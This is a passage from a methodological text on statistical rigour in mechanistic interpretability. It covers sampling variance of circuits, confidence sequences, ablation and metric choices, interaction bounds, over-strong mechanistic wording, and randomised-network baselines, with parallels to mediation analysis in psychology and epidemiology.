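A patched effect is exact for a single prompt pair, but the average over pairs is an estimate, because the researcher could have drawn other pairs. The backup head L10H6 had an average PIE of 0.309 ± 0.040 over the 1,000 pairs that Vaidvanathan and colleagues used. With 50 pairs, the margin would have been about ±0.18. Two researchers who tested the head on different sets of 50 pairs could easily get 0.25 and 0.40. If they had also used different ablation rules, they might wrongly attribute the gap to the rules. Before looking for a tipping point, the researcher should compare settings on the same pairs and put an interval around the difference.

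Psychologists have often handled this step badly. In *The "Goldilocks Zone"* (2020), Götz, O'Boyle and colleagues examined 2,569 tests of mediation published in five leading psychology journals in 2018 and 2019. Most tests of a stated hypothesis probably had too few participants to detect the effect reliably, yet 76 per cent supported the hypothesis. Confidence intervals that barely excluded zero were 3.6 to 4.4 times as common as intervals that barely included it. If researchers had reported what they found, the two should have been about equally common. Sample size also didn't predict whether an interval excluded zero, even though larger samples can detect smaller effects.

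Götz and colleagues attribute the pattern to questionable research practices. For example, a researcher might add participants until the interval excludes zero, or try several sets of control variables and report the one that gives such an interval. Journals that reject results just short of significance would produce a similar pattern.

### How much circuits vary between samples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured sampling error at each stage of a circuit search. They first patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. They take this as evidence that a component's causal effect is volatile, which may be too strong. If the effects follow a bell curve, such an edge has an effect in the same direction on about 98 per cent of prompts, and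 about 100 prompt pairs are enough to estimate its mean to within 10 per cent. With attribution patching, a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so a researcher needs roughly 400 pairs or more for the same precision.

Small errors become more serious when the researcher turns scores into a circuit, because each edge is either included or excluded. If the cut-off is 0.100 and two edges have true averages of 0.101 and 0.099, a slightly different set of prompts can reverse which one is included.

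To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new data sets by resampling the original prompts with replacement and repeated the whole search on each one. They used three tasks and three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters each. They also tried paraphrased prompts and fresh prompts from the same generator. They compared the resulting circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either.

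| How the prompts varied | Average Jaccard index | Circuit disagrees with full model |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% of prompts |
| New data sets from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72 per cent of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average index over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. None of these averages is above 0.8.

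Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that resampling imitates a small data set. But for a simple average, resampled and fresh data sets of the same size should vary about equally, so something else probably contributed. They didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so the last row covers fewer tasks than the others.

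The last column also limits what we can conclude from the instability. In one set of searches on the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits for indirect object identification disagreed with the full model on 69–82 per cent of prompts. Few researchers would publish a circuit with that much disagreement, even if it were stable. Measuring how much circuits vary among those that pass a reasonable faithfulness test would be more informative.

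### Intervals for researchers who check as they go

An ordinary 95 per cent interval is designed for a number of prompt pairs fixed beforehand. Generating more prompts is easy, so a researcher may be tempted to check the result after each batch and stop when it looks good. If a head has no effect and the researcher checks after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one of the ten intervals excludes zero is about 19 per cent.

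Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, instead proposes *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that all contain the true value with 95 per cent probability, however many times the researcher checks. The method applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the clean behaviour that a patch recovers.

The simplest version makes each successive interval stricter, so that the chances of error at all the checks add up to no more than 5 per cent. After 2,000 pairs, a standard interval for such a score, based on Hoeffding's inequality, has a margin of 0.030 but is valid only if the researcher looks once. The version that allows unlimited checks has a margin of 0.070.

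A second version is much tighter when the scores vary little. It tests each possible value of the average by betting against it. To test 0.90, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and repeatedly bets that the next score will be higher. If the average really is 0.90, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5 per cent. The researcher can therefore reject 0.90 as soon as the gambler has £20. If every score is 0.97 and each bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + 0.5 × (0.97 − 0.90) = 1.035, this takes 88 pairs.

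Asiaee applied both versions to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Copying the circuits' clean activations into corrupted runs recovered 95.9–97.2 per cent of the clean behaviour on average. The betting method needed 102 to 118 pairs to establish that recovery was at least 90 per cent, and its margin after 2,000 pairs was about 0.005. The simpler method needed 1,875 to 1,973 pairs for the three largest circuits and couldn't establish this for the two smallest with 2,000 pairs.

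These intervals are for recovery, a denoising measure that favours heads able to restore the answer by themselves. This helps explain how the three name movers alone recovered 96.4 per cent. Asiaee clips each recovery score to keep it between 0 and 100 per cent. If a patch recovers 140 per cent on one pair and 20 per cent on another, the average is 80 per cent before clipping and 60 per cent after, and the interval would be valid for the clipped average.

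Confidence sequences also let a researcher sample likely failures more often. Suppose someone tests whether a simplified version of a network responds to internal swaps in the same way as the original. The two always agree on 90 per cent of the possible swaps and agree half the time on the rest, so the true agreement is 95 per cent. If the researcher noticed the difficult swaps and made them half of the sample, the raw agreement would fall to 75 per cent. Weighting each difficult swap by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each ordinary one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 brings the average back to 95 per cent. The researcher has to choose how to sample the next swap before seeing its score, and must keep drawing some swaps at the original rates so that no weight becomes very large.

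Searching for failures in this way didn't always reduce the number of samples needed. For one simplified network that was already very accurate, the adaptive version needed 131 samples to establish 90 per cent agreement, while ordinary sampling needed 64. Asiaee finds the adaptive version more useful for discovering failures than for confirming that they are rare.

Neither version corrects for choosing the best of many candidates. If all 144 heads in GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.10 and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate would typically be about 0.23. One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent error rate among the 144 heads, which gives each head a 99.965 per cent interval instead of a 95 per cent one. Another is to choose the head on one set of prompts and measure it on a second set, where its estimate would probably be closer to 0.10.

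### Ablation rules and replacement values

Once the intervals are narrow enough, the researcher can vary the choices. Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that faithfulness scores are sensitive to the ablation method, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes. Since then, researchers have measured how much the circuits themselves change.

Méloux and colleagues ran one circuit-search method on the instruction-tuned Llama model, using the task of choosing a later year. The table compares the resulting circuits with the one found using mean ablation. The number of shared edges can be calculated from the circuits' sizes and the Jaccard index.

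| Replacement value | How the search combines scores across prompts | Edges | Shared with first circuit | Jaccard index | Disagrees with full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 19% |
| Corrupted prompt | Sum | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 20% |
| Corrupted prompt | Median | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 20% |
| Mean at each position in the text | Sum | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 41% |

The second circuit lies entirely inside the first, so the index of 0.571 reflects a difference in size rather than a disagreement about which edges matter. The third circuit does disagree with the first, since it shares only three edges with it and performs about equally well. The third circuit therefore doesn't support a claim that the model relies on any of the other 25 edges in the first, but all three circuits support the claim that some circuit of 30 edges or fewer matches the model on about 80 per cent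 of prompts.

The scoring method can affect which components a circuit includes more than the task does. Li and Subramani compared an integrated version of attribution patching, which averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, with relevance patching, which replaces the slope with another signal passed back through the layers. Circuits of heads and MLPs that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits that integrated attribution patching found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. A researcher who calls a circuit "the addition circuit" therefore needs to show that it depends more on addition than on the scoring method.

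Researchers who corrupt the prompt with random noise, as in causal tracing, also have to choose how much noise to add. Méloux and colleagues tried nine amplitudes between 0.01 and 5 in GPT-2 small. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between them was most variable at around 0.2. A study that uses a single amplitude near 0.2 could easily report a circuit that wouldn't appear at a slightly different amplitude.

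Researchers also choose how many values an intervention replaces. Asiaee simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and then swapped random units' activations between images. The simplified and original networks agreed on 99.0 per cent of tests when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, and on 68.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. The claim "at least 90 per cent agreement" therefore stops being true at some swap probability between 10 and 50 per cent, and a researcher should test intermediate values to find it.

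### Metrics

The choice of output metric can reverse which of two heads seems more important. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and ablating head A lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong words from 6 to 4 on easy prompts, while ablating head B lowers it from 0.5 to −0.5 on hard prompts. In logits, A has twice the effect of B. But the probability of the right word falls from 99.8 to 98.2 per cent for A and from 62 to 38 per cent for B, so by this metric B has about sixteen times the effect of A. The change in logit difference measures how strongly a head pushes towards the answer, while the change in probability also depends on how strongly the rest of the model favours that answer.

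Asiaee's digit experiments show when the choice of metric matters. He compared the simplified and original networks on whether they gave the same answer, how far apart their probabilities were, and the distance between their outputs. When each unit had a swap probability of at most 20 per cent, the intervals for the three measures overlapped. At 50 per cent, fidelity was 67.4 per cent when measured by matching answers and 57.8 per cent when measured by probabilities, and the intervals no longer overlapped. These were swap tests on a small image network, so they don't show how much the metric matters when patching heads in a language model. In circuit searches on language models, Méloux and colleagues found that two measures of disagreement were highly correlated.

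Checking several metrics usually takes little extra compute. If the researcher stores the model's scores for every word in each patched run, they can calculate any of these metrics later without running the model again. They do need a new run if the search uses the metric to decide which edges to keep.

### Prompts and circuit size

As earlier sections described, the noising and denoising rankings can agree under one corrupted prompt and disagree under another. The disagreement can also increase with model size. Vaidvanathan and colleagues reported that the correlation between the two rankings on the later-year task was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. A researcher who establishes that the direction of patching doesn't matter in a small model therefore has to check again in a larger one.

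Changing the prompts can also change the list of edges without changing what the circuit does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports this for common and rare tokens, with a similar result in a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement. In a sensitivity analysis that varied the prompts, the claim that these edges make up the circuit would fail, but not the claim that a circuit found on common words also works on rare ones. The paper suggests repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most of the repeats.

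A circuit's size depends on how the researcher defines and tests it. Suppose a search selects the edge from head A to head B. One test of the resulting circuit keeps every outgoing connection from A, and another keeps only the edge to B. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the first test could raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it restores many connections that the search had rejected.

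Li and Subramani varied circuit size by changing both the proportion of components selected on each prompt, from 1 to 30 per cent, and the proportion of prompts on which a component had to be selected to enter the task's shared circuit, from 50 to 100 per cent. At the settings they emphasise, 10 and 50 per cent, the shared circuit of heads and MLPs covered a median of 88.6 per cent of each prompt's own circuit. Raising the prompt threshold to 85 per cent reduced average coverage to 60.8 per cent, and requiring a component to appear on every prompt reduced it to 38.5 per cent. If "mostly" means more than half, the claim that the model uses mostly the same components on every prompt therefore fails at a prompt threshold somewhere between 85 and 100 per cent.

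Results for circuits made of individual neurons were more sensitive to the threshold. At the 50 per cent threshold, deleting these circuits reduced accuracy by about 51 points more than deleting random neurons did, relative to the model's original accuracy. At 85 per cent, few neurons remained in the circuits, and the gap fell to between 5 and 19 points. Reporting only the first number would hide this sensitivity.

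The smallest acceptable circuit also depends on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to lose. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) allows a drop of at most 5 percentage points. As a search removes edges, accuracy usually stays almost flat and then falls sharply. Publishing the whole curve of accuracy against circuit size would let readers choose their own tolerance and see whether the reported size lies on the flat part or near the drop.

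### A worked tipping point

The state of the rest of the network also affects a patching result, and a small example shows how to vary it. Let

Y = M + B + 2MB

where M is a head's activation and B is everything that bypasses it. Both go from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean prompt, so the total effect is 4. Suppose a researcher wants to claim that M carries most of it.

Changing M from 0 to 1 while holding B at some value t changes the output by 1 + 2t.

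| t, the state of everything else | 0 (corrupted) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching M | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Share of the total effect | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |

The claim that M carries most of the effect holds only when t is above 0.5. A researcher who noises M gets 75 per cent and accepts the claim, while one who denoises M gets 25 per cent and rejects it. Because M and B play the same role in the equation, noising B would also support the claim that B carries most of the effect. A fair report would give the range of 25 to 75 per cent and the tipping point of t = 0.5.

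In a transformer, the researcher can store, from both the clean and corrupted runs, the activations that bypass the head, and set them to a mixture with weight t on the clean activations and 1 − t on the corrupted ones. They then run the rest of the network twice, once with the head's clean activation and once with its corrupted one. The mixtures may be states that no prompt produces, so the checks on unfamiliar activations described earlier also apply.

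If the effect changes at a constant rate as t increases, the researcher can estimate the tipping point from the four usual runs. The effect at t is PIE + t × INT, where INT is the interaction, so it reaches a chosen threshold T at

t = (T − PIE) / INT

The name mover L9H6 has a PIE of 1.085 and an INT of −1.558, so with T set to 0 the formula gives t = 0.70. This means the head helps the model until the rest of the network is about 70 per cent of the way from its corrupted to its clean state, and does slight harm after that. The 0.70 is provisional because Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that INT grew roughly in proportion to the change in a head's own activation, but didn't test intermediate states of the bypass.

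In their group ablations, the effect of corrupting one head changed sign. In the intact model, corrupting the negative name mover L10H7 raised the logit difference by 1.25, so the head appeared to harm the answer. After they ablated the three name movers, corrupting L10H7 lowered the logit difference by 0.27. The claim that L10H7 works against the right answer therefore depends on the name movers being intact.

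### How large the interaction can be

The four usual runs measure only the two ends of the range of t, and a head's effect can change in between. Suppose

Y = B + M × (1 − 4B(1 − B))

Changing M from 0 to 1 raises Y by 1 when B is 0 or 1, but has no effect when B is 0.5. A researcher who tests only B = 0 and B = 1 would find that the NIE and PIE are equal and INT is 0, and would wrongly conclude that the state of B doesn't matter.

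Vaidvanathan and colleagues' bound on INT helps limit what could happen between the endpoints. Its three factors are the size of the head's change, the size of the change in what bypasses the head, and the greatest curvature of the output. In GPT-2 small, a head writes 768 numbers to the residual stream at each token, so the first factor is the square root of the sum of the 768 squared differences between the two prompts.

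The second factor is the corresponding distance for everything else that reaches the same place in the residual stream, including earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. If the prompts differ only in something that the head alone carries, this bypass doesn't change, so the head can't interact with it.

The third factor is the greatest curvature of the output anywhere in the region whose corners are the residual streams from the four runs. If the output is linear in the residual stream, this factor is zero, and so is INT, however different the prompts are. In the example with Y = M + B + 2MB, M and B each change by 1 and the greatest curvature is 2, so the bound is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, which equals the exact interaction.

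Moving the bypass only a fraction t of the way reduces the second factor in proportion, so M's effect at t differs from its PIE by at most t times the bound. Suppose a head's PIE is 60 per cent of the total effect. If the bound is 8 per cent of the total effect, the head accounts for at least 52 per cent at every t, so the claim that it carries most of the effect holds at all of them. If the bound is 30 per cent, the claim might fail at some t, and the researcher would have to run the intermediate values to check.

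Closer prompts reduce the first two factors. If M and B go from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, the bound falls from 2 to 0.5. The total effect is then 2.5, and M's share ranges from 40 to 60 per cent instead of 25 to 75. The claim that M carries most of the effect still fails at the midpoint of the new range, where M's share is 50 per cent, so closer prompts narrow the disagreement but may not remove it.

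The bound can be much larger than the real interaction because it ignores direction. Suppose the output is z₁ + z₂², the head changes only z₁, and the bypass changes only z₂, each by 1. The greatest curvature is 2, so the bound is 2, but the two effects add, so INT is 0. Finding the greatest curvature in a transformer is also difficult, since it could occur anywhere in the region. If the researcher measures curvature at a few points and takes the largest value, that value may be too low, so the bound is no longer guaranteed.

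Interaction also matters when researchers test their methods on artificial transformers. Tracr turns short programs into transformers whose correct circuits are known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these programs and found practically no interaction in 99 of them, because Tracr stores a program's variables separately and their effects usually add. A search method that works well on these programs might still fail on a trained language model in which the effects don't add.

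### Limits of varying the choices

A sensitivity analysis covers only the choices the researcher thought to list. In the earlier example, replacing an object with "snack" corrected many errors. A researcher who had varied the names, the templates and the ablation rule, but not the object, would have missed the object's effect.

Agreement across settings may also come from a mistake that all the settings share. Li and Subramani found largely the same heads and MLPs on every prompt in a Boolean logic task, yet deleting them did little more damage than deleting random components of the same kinds. Testing five prompt templates with the same scoring method wouldn't reveal that the task didn't particularly need these components.

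The range of settings tested can also decide the answer. Almost any claim will fail if the researcher adds enough noise to the prompt, and almost none will fail if they hardly change it. Researchers should justify each range before looking at the results, for instance by using only noise levels that reliably damage the model's answer. They should also report every setting they tried, because publishing only the most favourable one would repeat the practice that Götz and colleagues suspected in psychology.

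Testing every combination of choices quickly takes a lot of compute. Four ablation rules, three ways of corrupting the prompt, five templates and five circuit sizes make 300 combinations, or 30,000 circuit searches with 100 resamples each. Changing one choice at a time from a standard setting takes only 14 combinations, but it can miss a failure that occurs when two choices change together, just as patching one head at a time can miss an effect that appears only when two heads are patched together. A reasonable compromise is to change one choice at a time and then combine the settings that came closest to overturning the claim.

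Checking how a circuit's own edges work together is harder still. Senthil Kumar notes that a circuit of 13 edges has 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets, which a researcher can test exhaustively, whereas one of 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets. He therefore retrains the model slightly while removing edges, so that the behaviour depends on a smaller circuit. He could test every subset in 19 of the resulting circuits, and in 11 of those no smaller subset was good enough. These results apply to the retrained models. To extend them to the original model, a researcher has to show that it works in the same way, and similar output isn't enough to show that.

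## From a measured effect to a claim about mechanism

A sensitivity analysis tests a claim the researcher has already worded, and the wording can be wrong even if the measurement is right. If noising an attention head lowers the logit difference by 1.2 on a set of prompts, a researcher might write that the head carries the subject's number to the verb. That claim about mechanism goes beyond the measurement, because it implies that the head carries grammatical number rather than something correlated with it, that it does the same on other prompts, and that the model depends on it. Psychologists and epidemiologists often made the same move from effect to mechanism, usually with weaker evidence.

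### "Fully mediated"

Estimates of the direct effect c′ are almost never exactly zero, so researchers who followed Baron and Kenny called mediation "full" when c′ was no longer statistically significant. In the nutrition example, c′ is 5.5 out of a total effect of 12. If its standard error is 3, the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.4 to 11.4, and a researcher can report that diet fully mediates the effect, although the data are compatible with almost all of the effect bypassing diet. With four times as many participants, the standard error is 1.5, the interval runs from 2.6 to 8.4, and the same researcher would call the mediation "partial". The smaller study leads to the stronger claim only because its estimate of the direct effect is less precise.

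A significant indirect effect can also come from the wrong mediator. People who eat a lot of vegetables get slightly yellower skin, because the pigments build up there. Suppose the nutrition course works entirely by getting people to eat vegetables (V), but the researcher measures only skin tint (T) and heart health (Y):

V = A + e₁

T = V + e₂

Y = V + e₃

The error terms are independent, each with variance 1. The total effect of the course is 1, and all of it runs through V. Within each group, T has variance 2 and a covariance of 1 with Y, so b is 0.5. Since a is 1, the researcher would report that skin colour accounts for half of the course's effect. With 200 participants, the Sobel test would typically give a z above 4. If tint tracked diet more closely, with a variance of 0.1 for e₂, the reported share would rise to 91 per cent. Including V in the regression with T reduces the coefficient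 on T to 0, but a researcher can do that only if they thought of V and measured it.

The social psychologist Klaus Fiedler and his colleagues examined articles published in 2015 and found that only a minority of those with mediation analyses gave a theoretical argument beforehand for the causal chain they tested. Without such an argument, readers have little reason to prefer the tested mediator to others correlated with it. Some researchers compare rival accounts by swapping two variables in the diagram and keeping the version with the larger indirect effect. With one treatment, one mediator and one outcome, both versions can fit the data equally well, so the comparison can't show which is right.

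The review by Rijnhart and colleagues shows how rarely epidemiologists tried to rule out other explanations. Of the 174 observational studies from 2015 to 2019, 114 reported only models with a single mediator. Eighty-four were cross-sectional, so they had no record of which variable changed first. Forty-one adjusted for no confounders. Three included a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding, and a fourth discussed the issue but concluded that it had already adjusted for everything important. Twenty-eight used procedures, such as checking whether a series of coefficients is significant, that could support a claim that mediation was present but could not estimate the size of the indirect effect.

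Few studies tested for an interaction between exposure and mediator, and only two of the eight that found one included it in their estimates. Most studies printed a diagram of their model, but only 10 of the 130 diagrams showed any confounders. The other 120 showed arrows from exposure to mediator to outcome, but no other variables that might produce the same correlations.

In 2021, methodologists responded to poor reporting by publishing the AGReMA statement (A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses). Its 25 items include naming the effects to be estimated, setting out the assumed causal model, listing the assumptions behind a causal reading, and reporting sensitivity analyses. A study can meet every item and still be confounded, but readers would know which assumption to question. In the skin-tint study, the assumption that nothing else affects both tint and heart health would appear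 in print, and a reviewer might point out that eating vegetables could affect both.

### How claims grow in interpretability

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often interpretability researchers' wording goes beyond their methods. They took 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026 and scored each claim twice on Pearl's scale of association, intervention and counterfactual, once for its method and once for its wording. For methods, probing is associational, and patching and ablation are interventional. For wording, "correlates with" is associational, "causally affects" is interventional, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" are counterfactual. A claim has a gap if its wording scores higher than its method.

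Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5 per cent) had a gap. In 76 of these the wording was one level too high, typically because the paper turned a patching result into a statement about what a component does. In the other 23 it was two levels too high, as when a researcher trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" a concept. Claims in abstracts had gaps about as often as claims elsewhere (53.3 and 52.9 per cent), so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps. The average gap rate was 64 per cent for papers on finding circuits and 35 per cent for applied work.

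These figures are rough, because language models did the annotating. Claude Opus 4.5 first classified the claims with human oversight, and then seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, classified the same claims from a fixed prompt. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the seven was 0.66 on the level of the method and 0.56 on the level of the wording. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 beforehand as the threshold for substantial agreement. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 per cent for DeepSeek V3 to 66 per cent for Mistral Large, and was 42 per cent for Opus 4.5 on its second attempt. The models may also share biases, since they were probably all trained on the same interpretability papers.

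The coding rules also affect the rate. A claim that a layer "may encode" a concept got the same score as a claim that it does. "The circuit" counted as a claim that no other circuit exists, even though an author may only mean the circuit they found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims whose gap rested solely on such conventions, the overall rate fell to 47 per cent. The annotators' instructions place the verb "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which a probe would be enough to support.

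The scale also mixes different problems. The claim that a circuit is the only one concerns uniqueness, which Joshi and colleagues note is not a mismatch between levels. Researchers disagree about whether a patched run is a counterfactual, so not everyone would place patching at the middle level. The pilot therefore supports only the conclusion that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the experiments showed, not that the experiments were wrong. One paper with a large gap reverse-engineered a learned algorithm, and several other groups have replicated its findings.

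The following slips are common, and each has an alternative that costs only a few words.

| What the researcher found | Common wording | What remains open | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts a concept from layer 6 | "The model encodes the concept in layer 6" | Whether later layers use the information | "A probe can decode the concept from layer 6" |
| Patching a set of heads restores the behaviour | "The circuit for this task" | Whether other sets would do as well | "A circuit that restores the behaviour on these prompts" |
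| Ablating a set of heads lowers accuracy | "These heads are necessary" | Whether the damage depends on the replacement value | "Mean-ablating these heads lowers accuracy by 40 points" |
| Adding a direction makes refusals more frequent | "The model represents refusal here" | Whether the model uses this direction on ordinary prompts | "Adding this direction raises the refusal rate" |
| Editing a layer changes an answer | "The model stores the fact here" | Whether edits elsewhere would work | "Editing this layer changes the answer" |
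| An effect appears on one set of templates | "The model solves the task this way" | Whether it does so on other text | "On these templates, GPT-2 small relies on these heads" |

One paper in the pilot described components in one sentence as places that "store" facts and in another as mediating factual predictions, which is a weaker claim and an accurate one.

Calling a circuit "the circuit" rather than "a circuit" can have practical consequences. Suppose a company finds and disables a circuit through which its model gives instructions for picking locks. If the published paper calls it "the circuit", the company may expect the behaviour to disappear and stop looking for other circuits, even though another set of components may produce the same instructions when a request is worded differently.

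### Why an exact effect doesn't single out an explanation

Once a researcher has fixed the model, the prompts and the replacement value, a head's indirect effect is a definite number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this, but argues that a head with a large effect need not be *the* place where a mechanism resides. To show why, it gives an example in which an input X is either 0 or 1, components A and B each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either component is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every component outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same.

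| Circuit | Y when X = 0 | Y when X = 1 | Y when X = 0 and the researcher sets A to 1 | Y when X = 0 and the researcher sets B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits match the network perfectly on the first two columns of outputs. Two research teams could publish "A alone" and "B alone", each with 100 per cent faithfulness, although the two circuits share no components.

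Researchers often choose the smallest circuit that works, but here two circuits are equally small. No other general preference, such as one for elegance, can decide between them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Researchers can conclude from the first test only that either component is enough.

The last two columns do separate the circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components matches the network on every test. Adding tests can never enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In this example, though, the person designing the tests knew where the second route was. In a language model, a second route may operate only on some prompts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

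Probes have a different kind of ambiguity. Many classifiers can predict the same label equally well from the same activations, and they may disagree on new text. Researchers can reduce that problem by allowing only simple classifiers. When a network has redundant routes, researchers need more varied interventions, because restricting the explanations doesn't help, as the tie between A and B shows.

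Even identifying a unique circuit does not establish what its parts do. Suppose patching shows that one head carries the difference between "The key" and "The keys" to the verb. The head might respond to plural nouns, or to words that end in "s". The indirect effect on pairs like this one can be measured exactly, but it would be the same in either case. Testing "The children", which is plural without an "s", and "The bus", which is singular with one, would distinguish these explanations.

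### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some regions of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5 per cent threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 regions will look active by chance.

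*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which takes its title from that experiment, repeats it with BERT, a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. In each layer, they identified the main ways the activations varied and tested whether any correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

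Correcting for the number of tests would remove most of the first result, but not necessarily the second. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so even after mixing them, its activation for a sentence containing "terrible" may differ from its activation for one containing "wonderful". The probe learns this difference from labelled reviews. The knowledge of sentiment comes from the reviewers and the probe's training labels, and the network only has to preserve it.

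The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If B copies are analysed and k of them score at least as well as the real network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A conventional 5 per cent test therefore needs at least 20 copies, since the smallest possible p with 20 is 1/21, or 0.048. The researchers used 100 copies for each of three probing experiments.

| What the probe predicted | Result against a simple baseline | Result against randomised networks |
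|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer did much better than guessing | No layer was distinguishable, though later layers came closer |
| Part of speech of each word, from BERT | Best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers did better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, from Pythia 160M | Much better than guessing, even before the first layer | The final layers did better |

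In the third experiment, the randomised copies kept the trained word representations and had random weights only in the later layers. The word representations alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers increased it slightly. A researcher who compared the trained network only with guessing would have credited its layers with geographic information that was already in the word representations.

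If BERT fails to beat the random copies, the probe's score gives no evidence that training put information about sentiment into the model, though BERT may still have that information. The experiments used probes, and the same test needs some care when applied to patching. A randomised GPT-2 can't do the indirect object task, so the trained model will beat it on any measure of how well a circuit performs the task. That shows that the model learned something, but it is little evidence about a particular circuit.

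For a patching study, a comparison closer to the claim is more useful, such as Makelov and colleagues' randomised MLP or Li and Subramani's comparison with another task's circuit. Other options include a partly trained version of the model and random rotations of the activations at one layer. Several of these need at most one extra run, and none requires retraining the whole model.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

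Some claims about mechanism imply predictions that researchers can check. If a model stores a fact in a certain layer, changing that layer should be a good way to change the fact, which is why Meng and colleagues checked causal tracing with edits. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this prediction, mainly in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well editing that layer replaced the fact.

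The tracing results did not help in choosing which layer to edit. An edit could succeed in a layer where tracing found little effect. Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact, and in one of these tasks the tracing results were related to whether the edit succeeded. Even there, the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results for that fact.

The tracing measurements can still be correct despite this result, because tracing only restores a clean activation, whereas editing changes weights, which can push an activation somewhere that neither the clean nor the damaged run would take it. The same distinction applies in psychology and epidemiology. If the nutrition course doesn't change how much people exercise, its indirect effect through exercise is zero, yet an exercise programme might help their hearts more than any change in diet. A mediation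 study measures which variables carried the effect of the treatment studied, but a clinic choosing a new treatment needs to know how the outcome responds to changes that treatment didn't make.

### What would justify a stronger claim

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the estimand, the kind of intervention they used and the explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. The gap between the noising and denoising rankings on the indirect object task is a good argument for this.

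Joshi and colleagues also argue that theory can predict some failures before anyone uses a method. Suppose a researcher wants to find a model's representation of sentiment, but sentiment always changes with topic in the available text. No method that relies on such examples can separate the two, however well it scores. The researcher can predict this failure and collect pairs of texts in which only one changes. Critics can reply that precise wording doesn't add evidence, and that researchers can rarely check whether the theory's conditions hold in a large model. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework predicts such failures.

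*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering a chosen range of questions about the network. The researcher states the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and how errors are scored. Which explanation scores best is then a matter of fact, though another researcher might reasonably choose different questions. The researcher reports the remaining error, every explanation that fits about as well as the best one, and a comparison with randomised networks.

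One objection is that researchers could choose the questions to favour the explanation they prefer. The paper's defence is that they would have to declare the choice, and that dropping awkward questions can't make a perfectly fitting explanation unique, for the reason the two-component example shows. Researchers who object to settling for a set of candidates, because they believe a network implements one particular algorithm, still need evidence that rules out the other candidates. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, and this exemption matters because much of interpretability is still at that stage.

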